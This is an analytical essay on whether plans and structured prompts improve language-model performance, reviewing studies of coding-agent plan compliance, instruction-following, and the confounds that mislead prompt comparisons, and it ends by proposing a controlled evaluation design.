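In one of their examples, the agent started writing tests before it had looked for the bug. Reproduction first occurred at action 1, navigation at 5, patching at 8 and validation at 10. In the plan's order (navigation, reproduction, patching, validation), these positions are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing subsequence (1, 8, 10) has three of the four numbers, so the order score is 3/4. All four steps occurred and no others did, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Overall compliance is therefore 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91, although the agent didn't fix the bug.

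In another example, the agent went straight from navigation to patching and then submitted. It covered two of the four steps, and only those two could count towards the order score, so its coverage and order scores are both 0.5 and its overall compliance is about 0.63. Skipping a step therefore lowers compliance more than doing it out of order.

The scores measure only whether the agent performed a step, so an agent that writes a useless test for the bug gets the same credit for the reproduction step as one that writes a good test.

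### Eight versions of one plan

The main experiment used 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. None of these was near the frontier in December 2026, and only GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

The agents worked with the standard plan, with no plan, and with six altered versions of the plan. This table shows how many more or fewer tasks three of the models solved than they did with the standard plan.

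| Plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop |
| Reproduction removed | Notable drop | Notable drop | Drop |
| Validation removed | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change |
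| Reproduction moved after the patch | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | 191 → 196 solved |
| Standard plan repeated every five actions | Rise | Rise | Rise |

DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most when the plan was missing. Its results with the altered plans are hard to interpret because it often wrote its tool calls in a form that SWE-agent couldn't read, which ended the run. This happened on 349 tasks when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that even a harmless addition can destabilise the model's reasoning. A fault in how the model and SWE-agent worked together seems at least as likely, in which case these runs are very weak evidence about the effect of plans.

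The standard plan gives general advice on how to work, with no information about the particular bug. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small mostly worked that way without being told, which would explain why they did almost as well without the plan. The DeepSeek models tended to go from navigation to patching and stop there, so the plan gave them steps they would otherwise have left out. These results suggest that instructions about method help a model less when its training already covers them.

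Liu and colleagues also conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. This fits GPT-5 mini, which lost much more when the plan omitted validation than when it had no plan, but not DeepSeek-V3, which lost less from the missing validation step than from the missing plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only reproduction. The incomplete plan seems to have done harm because the omission acted as an instruction to skip the step. In the same way, a prompt that lists every step of the temperature calculation but omits checking the status of the figures could discourage a check that the model would have made unprompted.

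Repeating the plan comes closest here to testing the effect of presentation, since a reminder adds no new information. Reminders reduced violations and raised success for these models, as repeating the user's requirements did in the experiments on constraints. The plan at the top may lose influence as a long run fills up with file contents and error messages. Models that are better at using long prompts may need fewer reminders.

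Chance is a bigger problem for the small differences. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found that many results changed from run to run. GPT-5 mini got the same result all three times on 401 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. Because DeepSeek-V3's results varied on 174 of 497 tasks under the same plan, its gain of five tasks from the new order is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers repeated their analysis on the tasks with stable results and reached the same conclusions about the plans.

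### Compliance and success

Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) complied more closely with the standard plan on tasks they solved than on tasks they did not. DeepSeek-V3 also complied more closely on solved tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60), and GPT-5 mini complied less closely on solved tasks (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that following the plan helps all the agents.

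Even the two significant correlations don't show that following the plan helped, because a task's difficulty could affect both compliance and success. On an easy task, an agent can quickly find the bug, fix it and then test the fix. On a hard one, it may search and edit until it gives up or reaches its limit, so it neither solves the task nor completes the plan. For example, compliance was 13% lower on average on the 266 harder Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the study's second benchmark. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort there repeatedly navigating and patching, without reaching validation.

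A technical fault can produce the same correlation. When the plan omitted validation, DeepSeek-R1 covered an average of 55% of the planned steps on solved tasks and 20% on unsolved ones. Most of its runs ended early because of the tool-call errors, and a run that ends before producing a patch can't complete the plan or fix the bug.

GPT-5 mini, by contrast, followed the plan more closely on hard tasks than on easy ones. On easy tasks it often skipped reproducing the bug, especially when the bug report already included the location of the problem. This makes compliance look harmful, because hard tasks fail more often, even though following the plan may have helped on those tasks.

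This objection doesn't apply to the comparisons between plans, because each model attempted the same tasks with the same harness and only the plan changed. If DeepSeek-V3 solves fewer of the 497 tasks without the plan, differences in task difficulty can't be the reason. But these comparisons measure the effect of including a plan in the prompt, not the effect of following it. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its performance also fell the most without it. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can focus a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't follow it properly. A simpler explanation is that partial compliance was enough to help. An agent that validates its patch half the time does much better than one that never validates.

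High compliance can be equally misleading. Devstral-small followed the standard plan closely, covering the steps in the right order, so it appears to be the most compliant of the four models. But when the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. Its order score on solved tasks averaged 0.75, the same score an agent would get by always keeping the old order. Its earlier compliance evidently reflected its default order of work as much as the plan. Measuring how much a plan affects a model requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without the plan.

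Reliance on habit instead of the plan is a particular concern on SWE-bench Verified, because models may have seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro. An agent that remembers the fix doesn't need a plan to find it, which would make any plan look less useful than it is on new work. This is one reason to give more weight to SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark.

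Most studies of planning don't check whether agents follow their plans. Liu and colleagues point out that such work generally assumes they do. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), for example, an agent tries to fix a bug, condenses the record of its attempt into a short plan with reasons and limitations, then tries again with the plan in its prompt. This consistently raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, but the improvement could have come from a single fact in the plan, such as which file contains the bug, while the agent ignored the rest.

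### Instructions in real projects

The plans in SWE-agent are short, and researchers wrote the variations. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether coding agents followed instructions that developers had written for their own agents in files such as AGENTS.md. Earlier research on these files mostly described their contents.

They collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 linked commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 repositories. They kept only instructions for concrete actions whose results would be visible in the changed files. A language model then wrote small programs to check for each result. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed enough test cases and at least one independently written program confirmed its results.

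Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. The pattern varied with the type of instruction and the agent. If an agent followed each instruction 60% of the time, repeating them all might help. But if it always followed 60% of them and never followed the rest, the plan's writer would do better to find the ignored instructions and reword them or enforce them with software.

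The division doesn't show how much the files influenced the agents, though. Agents may consistently follow an instruction because it describes what they would do anyway, as Devstral-small did with the standard plan. The commits come from ordinary development, so there is no set of the same tasks done without the files for comparison. When agents never followed an instruction, the developer may have asked for something conflicting in the conversation, which a check of the changed files wouldn't detect.

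The controlled experiment on AGENTS.md files described earlier provides better evidence of influence. Voria and colleagues note that agents in that experiment used the tools named in a file far more often than tools the file didn't name. Since the agents used the files, ignoring them can't explain why the agents didn't solve significantly more tasks.

### Following a strategy for deduction

Coding agents leave a record of their actions, but a model that answers a logic question may leave only its written reasoning. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* tested whether that reasoning followed a strategy given in the prompt. Each question gave a list of facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true or false, which took one to three steps of deduction to work out. The lists included irrelevant statements and rules that contradicted ordinary knowledge, so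 a model couldn't answer from what it already knew.

The prompts explained three strategies from automated theorem proving, all of which would also work for the river-gauge review. A bottom-up reasoner starts from the facts, adds E2 and E3 to get the heat, uses the heat to find the temperature, and compares the temperature with the limit. A top-down reasoner starts from C1 and traces what it depends on, first to R2 and E7, then from R2 to R1, and so on back to the measurements. The third strategy, magic set transformation, works backwards to find the relevant entries and then forwards through those alone.

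An answer counted as faithful if it included all the necessary facts and rules in the order the strategy required. The table's faithful columns give the share of correct answers that met this standard.

| Model | Bottom-up, correct | Bottom-up, faithful | Top-down, correct | Top-down, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 94% | 98.7% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.3% | 99.7% | 95% | 72% |
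| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 98.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97% | 100% | 97% | 96.7% |

GPT-4 got its best score with the top-down prompt, which told it to work backwards, but more than half of its correct answers didn't use that strategy. The score therefore doesn't show that working backwards suits GPT-4. Since 96% of its correct answers contained every necessary step, about half had all the right steps in some other order. The model had probably gone back to reasoning forwards, as language models usually do. The prompt also explained an approach and gave the model a reason to write out its steps, which alone may account for the score. With a single worked example and no special strategy, GPT-4 got 94%.

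The reasoning models from 2025 followed the strategies in about 97 to 100% of their correct answers. This is the best sign so far that low compliance was partly a limitation of older models, and it agrees with OpenAI's guidance that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors. But the problems were tiny, and a model that can follow a strategy for three steps may not follow one for 300. Accuracy was also so close to 100% that the experiment couldn't show whether following a strategy improves reasoning. A model with hidden reasoning, such as o3, could also solve the problem its own way and then present the steps in the requested order, so its written answer may not show how it reached its conclusion.

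### Departing from a plan

Low compliance is not always a fault. GPT-5 mini tends to skip reproducing bugs on easy tasks, which looks similar to a good engineer skipping that step for a misspelled word, even after being told to reproduce every bug before fixing it.

Some tasks that agents solved only without a plan also suggest that following a plan can do harm. GPT-5 mini had 34 such tasks, Devstral-small had 28, DeepSeek-V3 had 23 and DeepSeek-R1 had 11. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect test for the bug. The model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test and never succeeded. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have remembered the fix from training.

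Chance probably explains many of these successes. Counting only tasks with stable results under the standard plan leaves 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of those may also be luck, because an agent that solves a task 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%).

Reminding agents of the plan raised their success rate, which should not have happened if they departed from it only for good reason. They probably forgot the plan in some of those cases. Yet even with a reminder every five actions, GPT-5 mini covered only 71% of the planned steps on the tasks it solved, compared with 75% on those it failed. If a model keeps skipping a step it has just been reminded of and still succeeds, it is more likely to be skipping the step deliberately than forgetting it.

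That distinction doesn't settle what a model should do in an engineering review, because some steps exist for other people's benefit. C12 requires a correct maintenance manual before the first installation, whether or not the model thinks the technicians need one. Projects have similar rules for AI contributions, such as bans and requirements to disclose the use of AI. An agent that breaks one of these rules has failed even if its code works, and Voria and colleagues cite evidence that agents don't always obey them.

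The team could handle this by separating the steps that the model may change from those it may not. It could let the model choose the order of the calculations, but require a status check for every figure and an explanation for any skipped step. An explanation doesn't prove that the model made the other checks, so for the mandatory ones the team should ask for something it can inspect, such as the entry that gives the battery's current limit.

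## How access, easy tasks and prompting habits mislead

Many people judge structured prompts by trying one and seeing whether the answer improves. This is weak evidence if something else (a confound) changed at the same time. For example, they may also have used a stronger model or added information while listing the steps. The choice of task can also mislead, because no prompt can improve on an answer that is already right.

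### One product name, several models

"ChatGPT" and "Claude" are product names, and the model that answers depends on the user's access tier. The table shows some of the differences, based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* and the limits Google listed in April 2026.

| | Free | Lower-priced plan | Higher-priced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
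| Models in ChatGPT's ordinary chat | GPT-5.6 Luna | Plus: GPT-6 Sol, up to "High" | Pro: GPT-6 Sol, up to "Extra High", and GPT-6 Pro |
| Access to Claude Fable | None | Pro: pay as you go | Max and Ultra: up to half the weekly limit |
| Text that Gemini can take in at once | 32,000 tokens | Plus: 128,000 tokens | Pro and Ultra: 1 million tokens |

Two people on the same plan may still get different models. OpenAI is introducing GPT-6.2 gradually, so "Latest" means GPT-6.2 for some subscribers and GPT-6 for others. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from October 2026, a default preset in Work, the company's agent for longer jobs, might give some users GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort and others GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

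The model a user gets also depends on where they type. Notebookcheck reported that in September, Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex but not in ordinary chat. One model name can also cover two versions. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company tuned that model for chat, with tighter formatting and less extra detail, and left the version in Work and Codex unchanged. An engineer who wants reasons for 200 verdicts might find the chat version worse, however the prompt is laid out.

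The model can also change partway through a comparison. When a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. According to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, how much an allowance covers in those products depends on the model, task and settings. A long structured prompt at high effort probably uses up the allowance faster than a short plain one.

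Claude switches models for a different reason. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that automated checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 flag risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. An Opus model then answers and stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The checks also cover files and search results, so a document attached to a review could trigger the switch. Claude shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name, so an attentive user can catch it. In the API, Anthropic switches models only if the developer has set this up.

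Limits on length are harder to notice. Google estimates that a million tokens is about 1,500 pages, so 32,000 tokens is about 48 pages. If someone on the free plan uploads a 100-page engineering review, Gemini may not take all of it into account. A label marking E6 as withdrawn can't help if it is on a page the model never processes. The subscriber with a million tokens wouldn't have this problem and might conclude that labels work.

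Companies' published scores are a poor guide to what a typical user gets. For example, the scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* are for the highest available effort level unless otherwise noted.

These differences can favour either prompt, and can lead two people to opposite conclusions from the same test, as would have happened if one had tested the detailed JSON schema on Haiku and the other on Sonnet. The simplest remedy is to run both prompts through the API with the same named model, effort setting and tools. Someone who has only the app can alternate between the prompts, so that a change of model affects both, and note which model answered each time.

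### Differences between harnesses

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much the harness matters compared with the model. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of the same models in more than one harness and records accuracy and cost. They predicted accuracy from only the benchmark and the price of a run, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the harness as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

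This doesn't mean that the choice of harness usually matters more than the choice of model. The analysis holds price constant, and stronger models tend to cost more, so it removes part of the difference between models before measuring it. Most of the harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, and their designers may have tailored them to its tasks. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the results depend on the general-purpose harness they used as a baseline. The other harnesses would have looked better against a worse baseline.

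The changes in ranking are easier to interpret. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

On GAIA, τ between the rankings in two harnesses was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, (1 + 0.17) ÷ 2, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in the benchmark's own harness tended to do worse than the others in Claude Code.

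Tools alone can make a large difference. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on a set of computational problems fell by 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for GPT-5-nano when the models had no tools. Someone who tries a plain prompt in a chat window and a structured one in Codex could easily mistake the effect of tools for an effect of layout.

### Studies of older models

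Reading published research avoids some of these problems, but the models in it are often old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. For those from 2026, the newest model tested was typically 531 days old, and 97% of the publications appeared after the developer had released a successor. Faster peer review would only partly help, because among journal articles with usable dates, the median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Publication took a median of 137 more days.

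Gabashvili's sample draws heavily on medicine, while research on prompting often appears first as preprints, which are posted before peer review. The median lag for preprints in 2026 was 228 days. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), randomised trials were 2.81 model generations behind the frontier, compared with 1.73 for preprints, so the most rigorous studies tended to test the oldest models.

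Age is only part of the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers and separated three causes:

- The researchers tested an old model.
- They tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available.
- They didn't report settings such as reasoning, tools and harness.

On an index of general capability, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers don't give a test date, so the audit often estimated it. For the 746 papers that did give one and tested a model included in the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. The typical gap may therefore be much smaller than 10.45 points, although researchers who report their dates may also take more care to use current models.

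The missing settings are a more serious problem for anyone asking whether reasoning models need explicit structure. Of 524 papers on models that can reason, only 111 reported whether reasoning was turned on. Readers of the other 413 can't tell whether a gain from a "think step by step" prompt came from a model that was already reasoning.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that even a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it was run on a product that routes requests between models, or with an unreported harness.

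Results from older models can understate or overstate how much a prompting method helps current ones, so readers can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. The phased guidance in *Cognitive Foundations* helped stronger models more, so a study of weak models would have understated its value. "Think step by step" helped models without built-in reasoning more, so a study of older models would overstate how much it helps now.

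### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If a model gets every answer right with each of two prompts, even a perfect comparison can't show whether one prompt is better. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, the model fails almost every time, and a small improvement still leaves it failing.

Suppose the river-gauge team tests a prose prompt and a structured prompt, each on 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard reviews. The table gives invented pass rates and three ways of describing the gain. The odds are the number of passes divided by the number of failures.

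| Reviews | Prose | Structured | Raw gain | Normalised gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 98% | 2 points | 50% | 2.0 |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 40% | 2.3 |
| Hard | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2% | 2.0 |

The raw gain from structure is ten times as large on medium reviews as on the others. The normalised gain is largest on easy reviews, where structure removes half of the failures. The improvement in odds is about the same at all three difficulty levels. All three measures are correct, but someone who reports only one can make the benefit appear to grow, shrink or stay the same as tasks get harder.

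No measure can make up for the lack of evidence at the extremes. The normalised gain of 50% on easy reviews reflects a drop from four failures to two. Each two-point gain has a standard error of 2.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. An 80% chance of detecting the gain on easy reviews would require about 1,140 reviews with each prompt, compared with about 90 for the gain on medium reviews.

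When models already score near the maximum, a better prompt has little room to raise their scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) illustrates this problem with eight reasoning models tested on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It compared a minimal prompt with a structured one on 1,037 questions. The structured prompt told the model to identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong answer with a reason, and confirm its choice. A third prompt allowed only the letter of the answer. Ku found no significant overall difference between the prompts for any model, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the results were equivalent to within 2 points.

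But GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the minimal prompt, so a structured prompt that fixed all of its roughly 12 errors would have added only 1.2 points and still have counted as equivalent. The test therefore couldn't detect a benefit from structure. It could have detected harm, since turning off thinking lowered the strongest models' accuracy by up to 8 points.

The weaker models in the study are more informative. QwQ-32B got about 70 questions wrong with the minimal prompt, and the structured prompt raised its score by 0.1 points. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had far more room to improve. One gained 1.2 points and the other lost 1.5, but neither change was significant. These results are some evidence that this kind of structure doesn't help, though small models may be unable to carry out the procedure.

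When a task is so hard that almost every attempt fails, the scoring method can hide a benefit. Suppose structure raises a model's accuracy on each verdict from 90% to 95% in a review with 200 constraints. The average number of wrong verdicts falls from 20 to 10, which would save engineers a lot of checking. Counting correct verdicts would show this improvement, but a test that requires a perfect review would not, because the chance of getting all 200 right is below one in 20,000 with or without structure.

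### Problems that models have seen before

Models can score near the ceiling on hard problems if they have seen them before. This may happen on SWE-bench Verified, where a model that remembers a fix doesn't need a plan. Ku included one test from April 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on it, almost the same as on the 1,037 older questions, so memory probably doesn't explain its high scores in that study.

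Memorization can also make structure look harmful. A plain prompt often repeats a published problem word for word, while a structured prompt breaks it into labelled pieces. If the original wording helps the model recall the answer, the plain prompt has an advantage that it wouldn't have on a new problem.

Srivastava and colleagues guard against exact recall by using software to generate new problems. Each task has more than 10^15 possible versions, and a program confirms the correct answer, or lists them all if there are several. The tasks have three difficulty levels. On the hard ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.2% and Qwen2.5-72B 33.4%, which would leave plenty of room for a better prompt to show an effect.

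However, the same method still works when the numbers change, and the hard tasks include Sudoku, N-Queens and the Tower of Hanoi, which have well-known solution methods. Srivastava and colleagues count a learned strategy as real ability, which is reasonable for a test of reasoning. But comparing prompts on these puzzles would probably understate how much a plan can help with an unfamiliar engineering task.

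### How wording and scoring change the result

People also get misleading results when they compare two prompts on a single favourite problem. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed between these two prompts by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another.

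Meincke and colleagues chose those questions because the differences were large, but with 100 attempts per prompt, chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large. Over all 198 questions, GPT-4o did about equally well with both prompts. A user who tried both prompts on the first question would therefore find a large, real effect that doesn't apply to the questions in general.

They also varied the standard for passing a question. The strictest required all 100 answers to be right, another at least 90, and the most lenient 51. The choice of standard changed the apparent effect of structure when they compared prompts with and without an instruction to answer in a fixed sentence. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher each model's pass rate was with the instruction than without it.

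| Correct answers required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 out of 100 | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| At least 90 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| At least 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The instruction made the models more consistent, but it didn't significantly change how many questions they usually got right. Whether it helped therefore depends on the standard used. It would help an engineer who needs the same correct verdict every time, but not one who runs each review many times and takes the majority verdict.

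GPT-4o is an old model that doesn't reason before answering, and newer ones may depend less on wording. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that this sensitivity remains but has changed form. In this account, later models need fewer carefully chosen examples but can still react to phrasing, the requested format and the available tools.

Running the same prompt many times doesn't show how much its wording affects the results. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models received the same gene-expression data with two similar prompts and chose different sets of genes, even though each prompt gave very stable results when repeated. The two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been a correct response to different instructions. Either way, a comparison of prose and structure needs several wordings of each, or it may only show that one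 particular paragraph is better than one particular list.

### When the plain prompt gets the same benefit

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that models often reasoned in writing when the prompt asked only for the final answer. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time on average.

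To force a direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, the gain from step-by-step prompting on 398 mathematics problems was 2.7 points over the direct answers it gave when asked for them and 16.0 points over the forced ones.

The reason is that Qwen4-Max had written long answers to 79% of the problems when asked for the answer alone. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% could improve, and 21% of 16.0 is 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

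On grade-school mathematics, showing the models five solved questions, with answers but no working, appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested and raise it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The examples had cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. They seem to have helped a little, but also to have discouraged the models from reasoning, which lowered accuracy by more.

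Something similar could happen in the river-gauge review. A strong model given the prose version may list the figures and their status in its hidden reasoning before it calculates anything. A written list would then add little, even if the model needs to make such a list to get the answer right. The small gain is what matters to an engineer deciding whether to spend an hour writing the list, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that lists are unimportant for reasoning. In the strongest models, nobody can turn off the hidden reasoning to test whether the answer depends on making a list.

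### What a careful writer adds

Writing a structured prompt usually adds facts and decisions as well as structure. While filling in the status of E5, the engineer may notice that nobody has checked the air temperature and find a record of it. Adding the record makes the prompt better, but it would also improve a prompt written as an ordinary paragraph.

In the extreme case, the plan contains the answer. An instruction to "confirm that 58 °C exceeds the 55 °C limit" leaves the model almost nothing to work out. Reviewers of SkillsBench checked for such leaks, but an engineer who writes a plan after solving the problem may not notice one.

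People also tend to write a careful plan only after a plain prompt has failed, which can make the plan seem to help even when it doesn't. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of review right half the time, whatever the prompt. If an engineer adds structure only to the reviews that failed, about half of them will now pass. Sending the same prompt again would have worked just as well, because the failures were partly bad luck.

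Extra attempts exaggerate the benefit of a carefully written prompt. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. Someone who tries a plain prompt once and a carefully written one three times will see a difference of 37.5 percentage points, even if the prompts are equally good. Memory can also exaggerate the benefit, since a true success rate of 50% will feel like 67% if the user remembers every success with a careful plan but only half of the failures.

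Researchers revise their prompts too, but they seldom report it. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025) is an exception. A researcher ran a prompt on the dataset, judged the output and revised the prompt until satisfied with the result, which took five prompts. Revising a prompt can improve it, but choosing the best score also selects for luck. If five prompts all had a true success rate of 60%, and someone tested each on a different set of 50 tasks, the highest score would average about 68%.

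Usage data shows that more experienced users tend to get better results, but not why. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. The study covered more than a million conversations, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the difference in success rates at about 5 percentage points, or 4 after adjusting for the task, model, use case and country.

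Anthropic attributes the difference to habits and strategies that users develop. Some of it could also arise because people who get poor results are more likely to stop using Claude. Claude judged from the transcripts whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may have rated conversations with clearly stated goals more favourably because such goals are easier to check against the outcome.

Even if experience improves results, well-organised prompts may not be the cause. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled users worked with the model step by step, refining their goals and questioning its output, in 93% of their interactions, compared with under 1% for the least skilled. The skilled users also took on more complex tasks. The extra rounds of correction would make their prompts look more effective than they are, while the harder tasks would make them look less effective.

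An engineer can remove much of this bias by deciding in advance which reviews to test and how many attempts each prompt gets, then recording every result. It is harder to put everything the engineer learned while writing the structured version back into the prose version.

### A false success and a false failure

Suppose an engineer on the river-gauge team has a Plus subscription. She types her first prompt into the ordinary chat at a low setting and includes both power figures for the new radio, but doesn't specify which one to use. The model uses the data sheet's 1.5 watts and approves the change. She then spends an hour writing a structured version in which R1 refers to the bench measurement, and runs it in Work with GPT-6 Astra. The first two attempts go wrong, but on the third the model gets 58 °C and rejects the radio.

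She concludes that labels and dependencies made the model reason better. But she also told the model which figure to use, switched to a stronger model and gave it two extra attempts, so the labels and dependencies may have made no difference. To check, she tries the structured prompt on ten simpler reviews, and Astra gets them all right. This doesn't confirm her conclusion, because Astra might have got all ten right from her original prose.

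Her colleague has the $200 Pro plan and years of practice at writing specifications. He already states in his prose which figures are current and what depends on them. He tries 20 short checks like C1 with GPT-6 Pro, and both versions pass all 20. That result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14% for either version, and it doesn't show how either would perform on a review with 200 constraints.

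He then runs long reviews, starting with all the prose versions. By the time he gets to the structured ones, he has reached his weekly limit, and GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort answers four-fifths of them. Suppose GPT-6 Pro gets 80% of the verdicts right with prose and would get 85% with status labels, while GPT-5.6 gets 70% with labels. The structured reviews will then average 73%. He will report that structure lowers accuracy by 7 points, when it would have raised it by 5 if GPT-6 Pro had answered every review.

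## An evaluation that could settle the question

None of the experiments so far gave a frontier model the same long technical review twice, once in ordinary paragraphs and once with the dependencies and evidence states laid out. Researchers could build that test on the river-gauge review. It would need far more tasks than most of the earlier studies used, and more than two prompts, because a difference in performance between the two versions could have several causes.

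### Five versions of each review

Every version would include the same source documents: the constraints, the radio's data sheet, the bench and chamber measurements, the battery test, and the March notice withdrawing the old battery's limit. A careful reader could reach every verdict from these alone. If the bare task lacked a necessary fact, any version that supplied it would be bound to score higher, as happened when Sha and colleagues tested skills that explained invented rules.

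The versions differ in what the prompt adds to the documents:

- Bare task: only an instruction to give a verdict on each constraint.
- Prose: an account, in paragraphs, of which figures are current, what depends on what, and what to check. For example, "For the radio's power, use the bench measurement, which contradicts the data sheet."
- Explicit structure: the same account as labelled entries, such as "R1. Heat in the box. Depends on E2, E3."
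- Uninformative markup: the sentences of the prose version in their original order, each with an arbitrary identifier, the label "Status: noted" and a pointer to the next sentence. The labels have to be true but useless, because false dependencies would make this a wrong plan.
- Wrong plan: the structured version with one mistake. It marks E6, the old 60 °C battery limit, as verified and makes C1 depend on it. The March notice is still among the documents, so the model can catch the mistake.

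| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Prose against bare task | The value of the added account, whatever its layout |
| Explicit structure against prose | The value of the layout, with the content held fixed |
| Uninformative markup against prose | The effect of identifiers, labels and line breaks by themselves |
| Explicit structure against uninformative markup | Whether the labels help because of what they express |
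| Wrong plan against explicit structure | How far the model relies on the plan |
| Wrong plan against bare task | Whether a slightly wrong plan is worse than none |

The bare prompt is shorter than the others, so on some tasks it should also carry an equally long passage about unrelated equipment.

The hardest part is keeping the content of the prose and structured versions the same. *SkillJuror* made one version of each skill from the other, and *Capacity, Not Format* matched its JSON prompt with detailed prose. A new test could do both, with the writer starting from paragraphs in half the tasks and from structured entries in the other half. Otherwise one form would always be a translation, and translations tend to be clumsier. A second person would confirm that both versions state every dependency and every status.

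Chen and colleagues also ran the skills in their original form, a check worth copying. The original form passed 172 of 410 runs, the same number as the flattened rewrite, which makes it less likely that the rewriting had lost something useful.

### Varying the difficulty

A single level of difficulty could easily be too low or too high to show an effect, so the test should separately vary the length of the reference chains, the number of constraints, and the number of times the evidence changes. Chain length is the number of entries, each depending on the one before, that lead from a measurement to a verdict. The temperature check has a chain length of three (R1, R2 and C1).

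| Setting | Chain length | Constraints | Changes of evidence state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base review | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Longer chains | 10 or 30 | 12 | 2 |
| More constraints | 3 | 50 or 200 | 2 |
| More changes | 3 | 12 | 10 or 40 |
| Everything harder | 30 | 200 | 40 |

Harder reviews would also be longer, and length alone could lower scores. Padding every review to the same length with records of other equipment would remove that difference.

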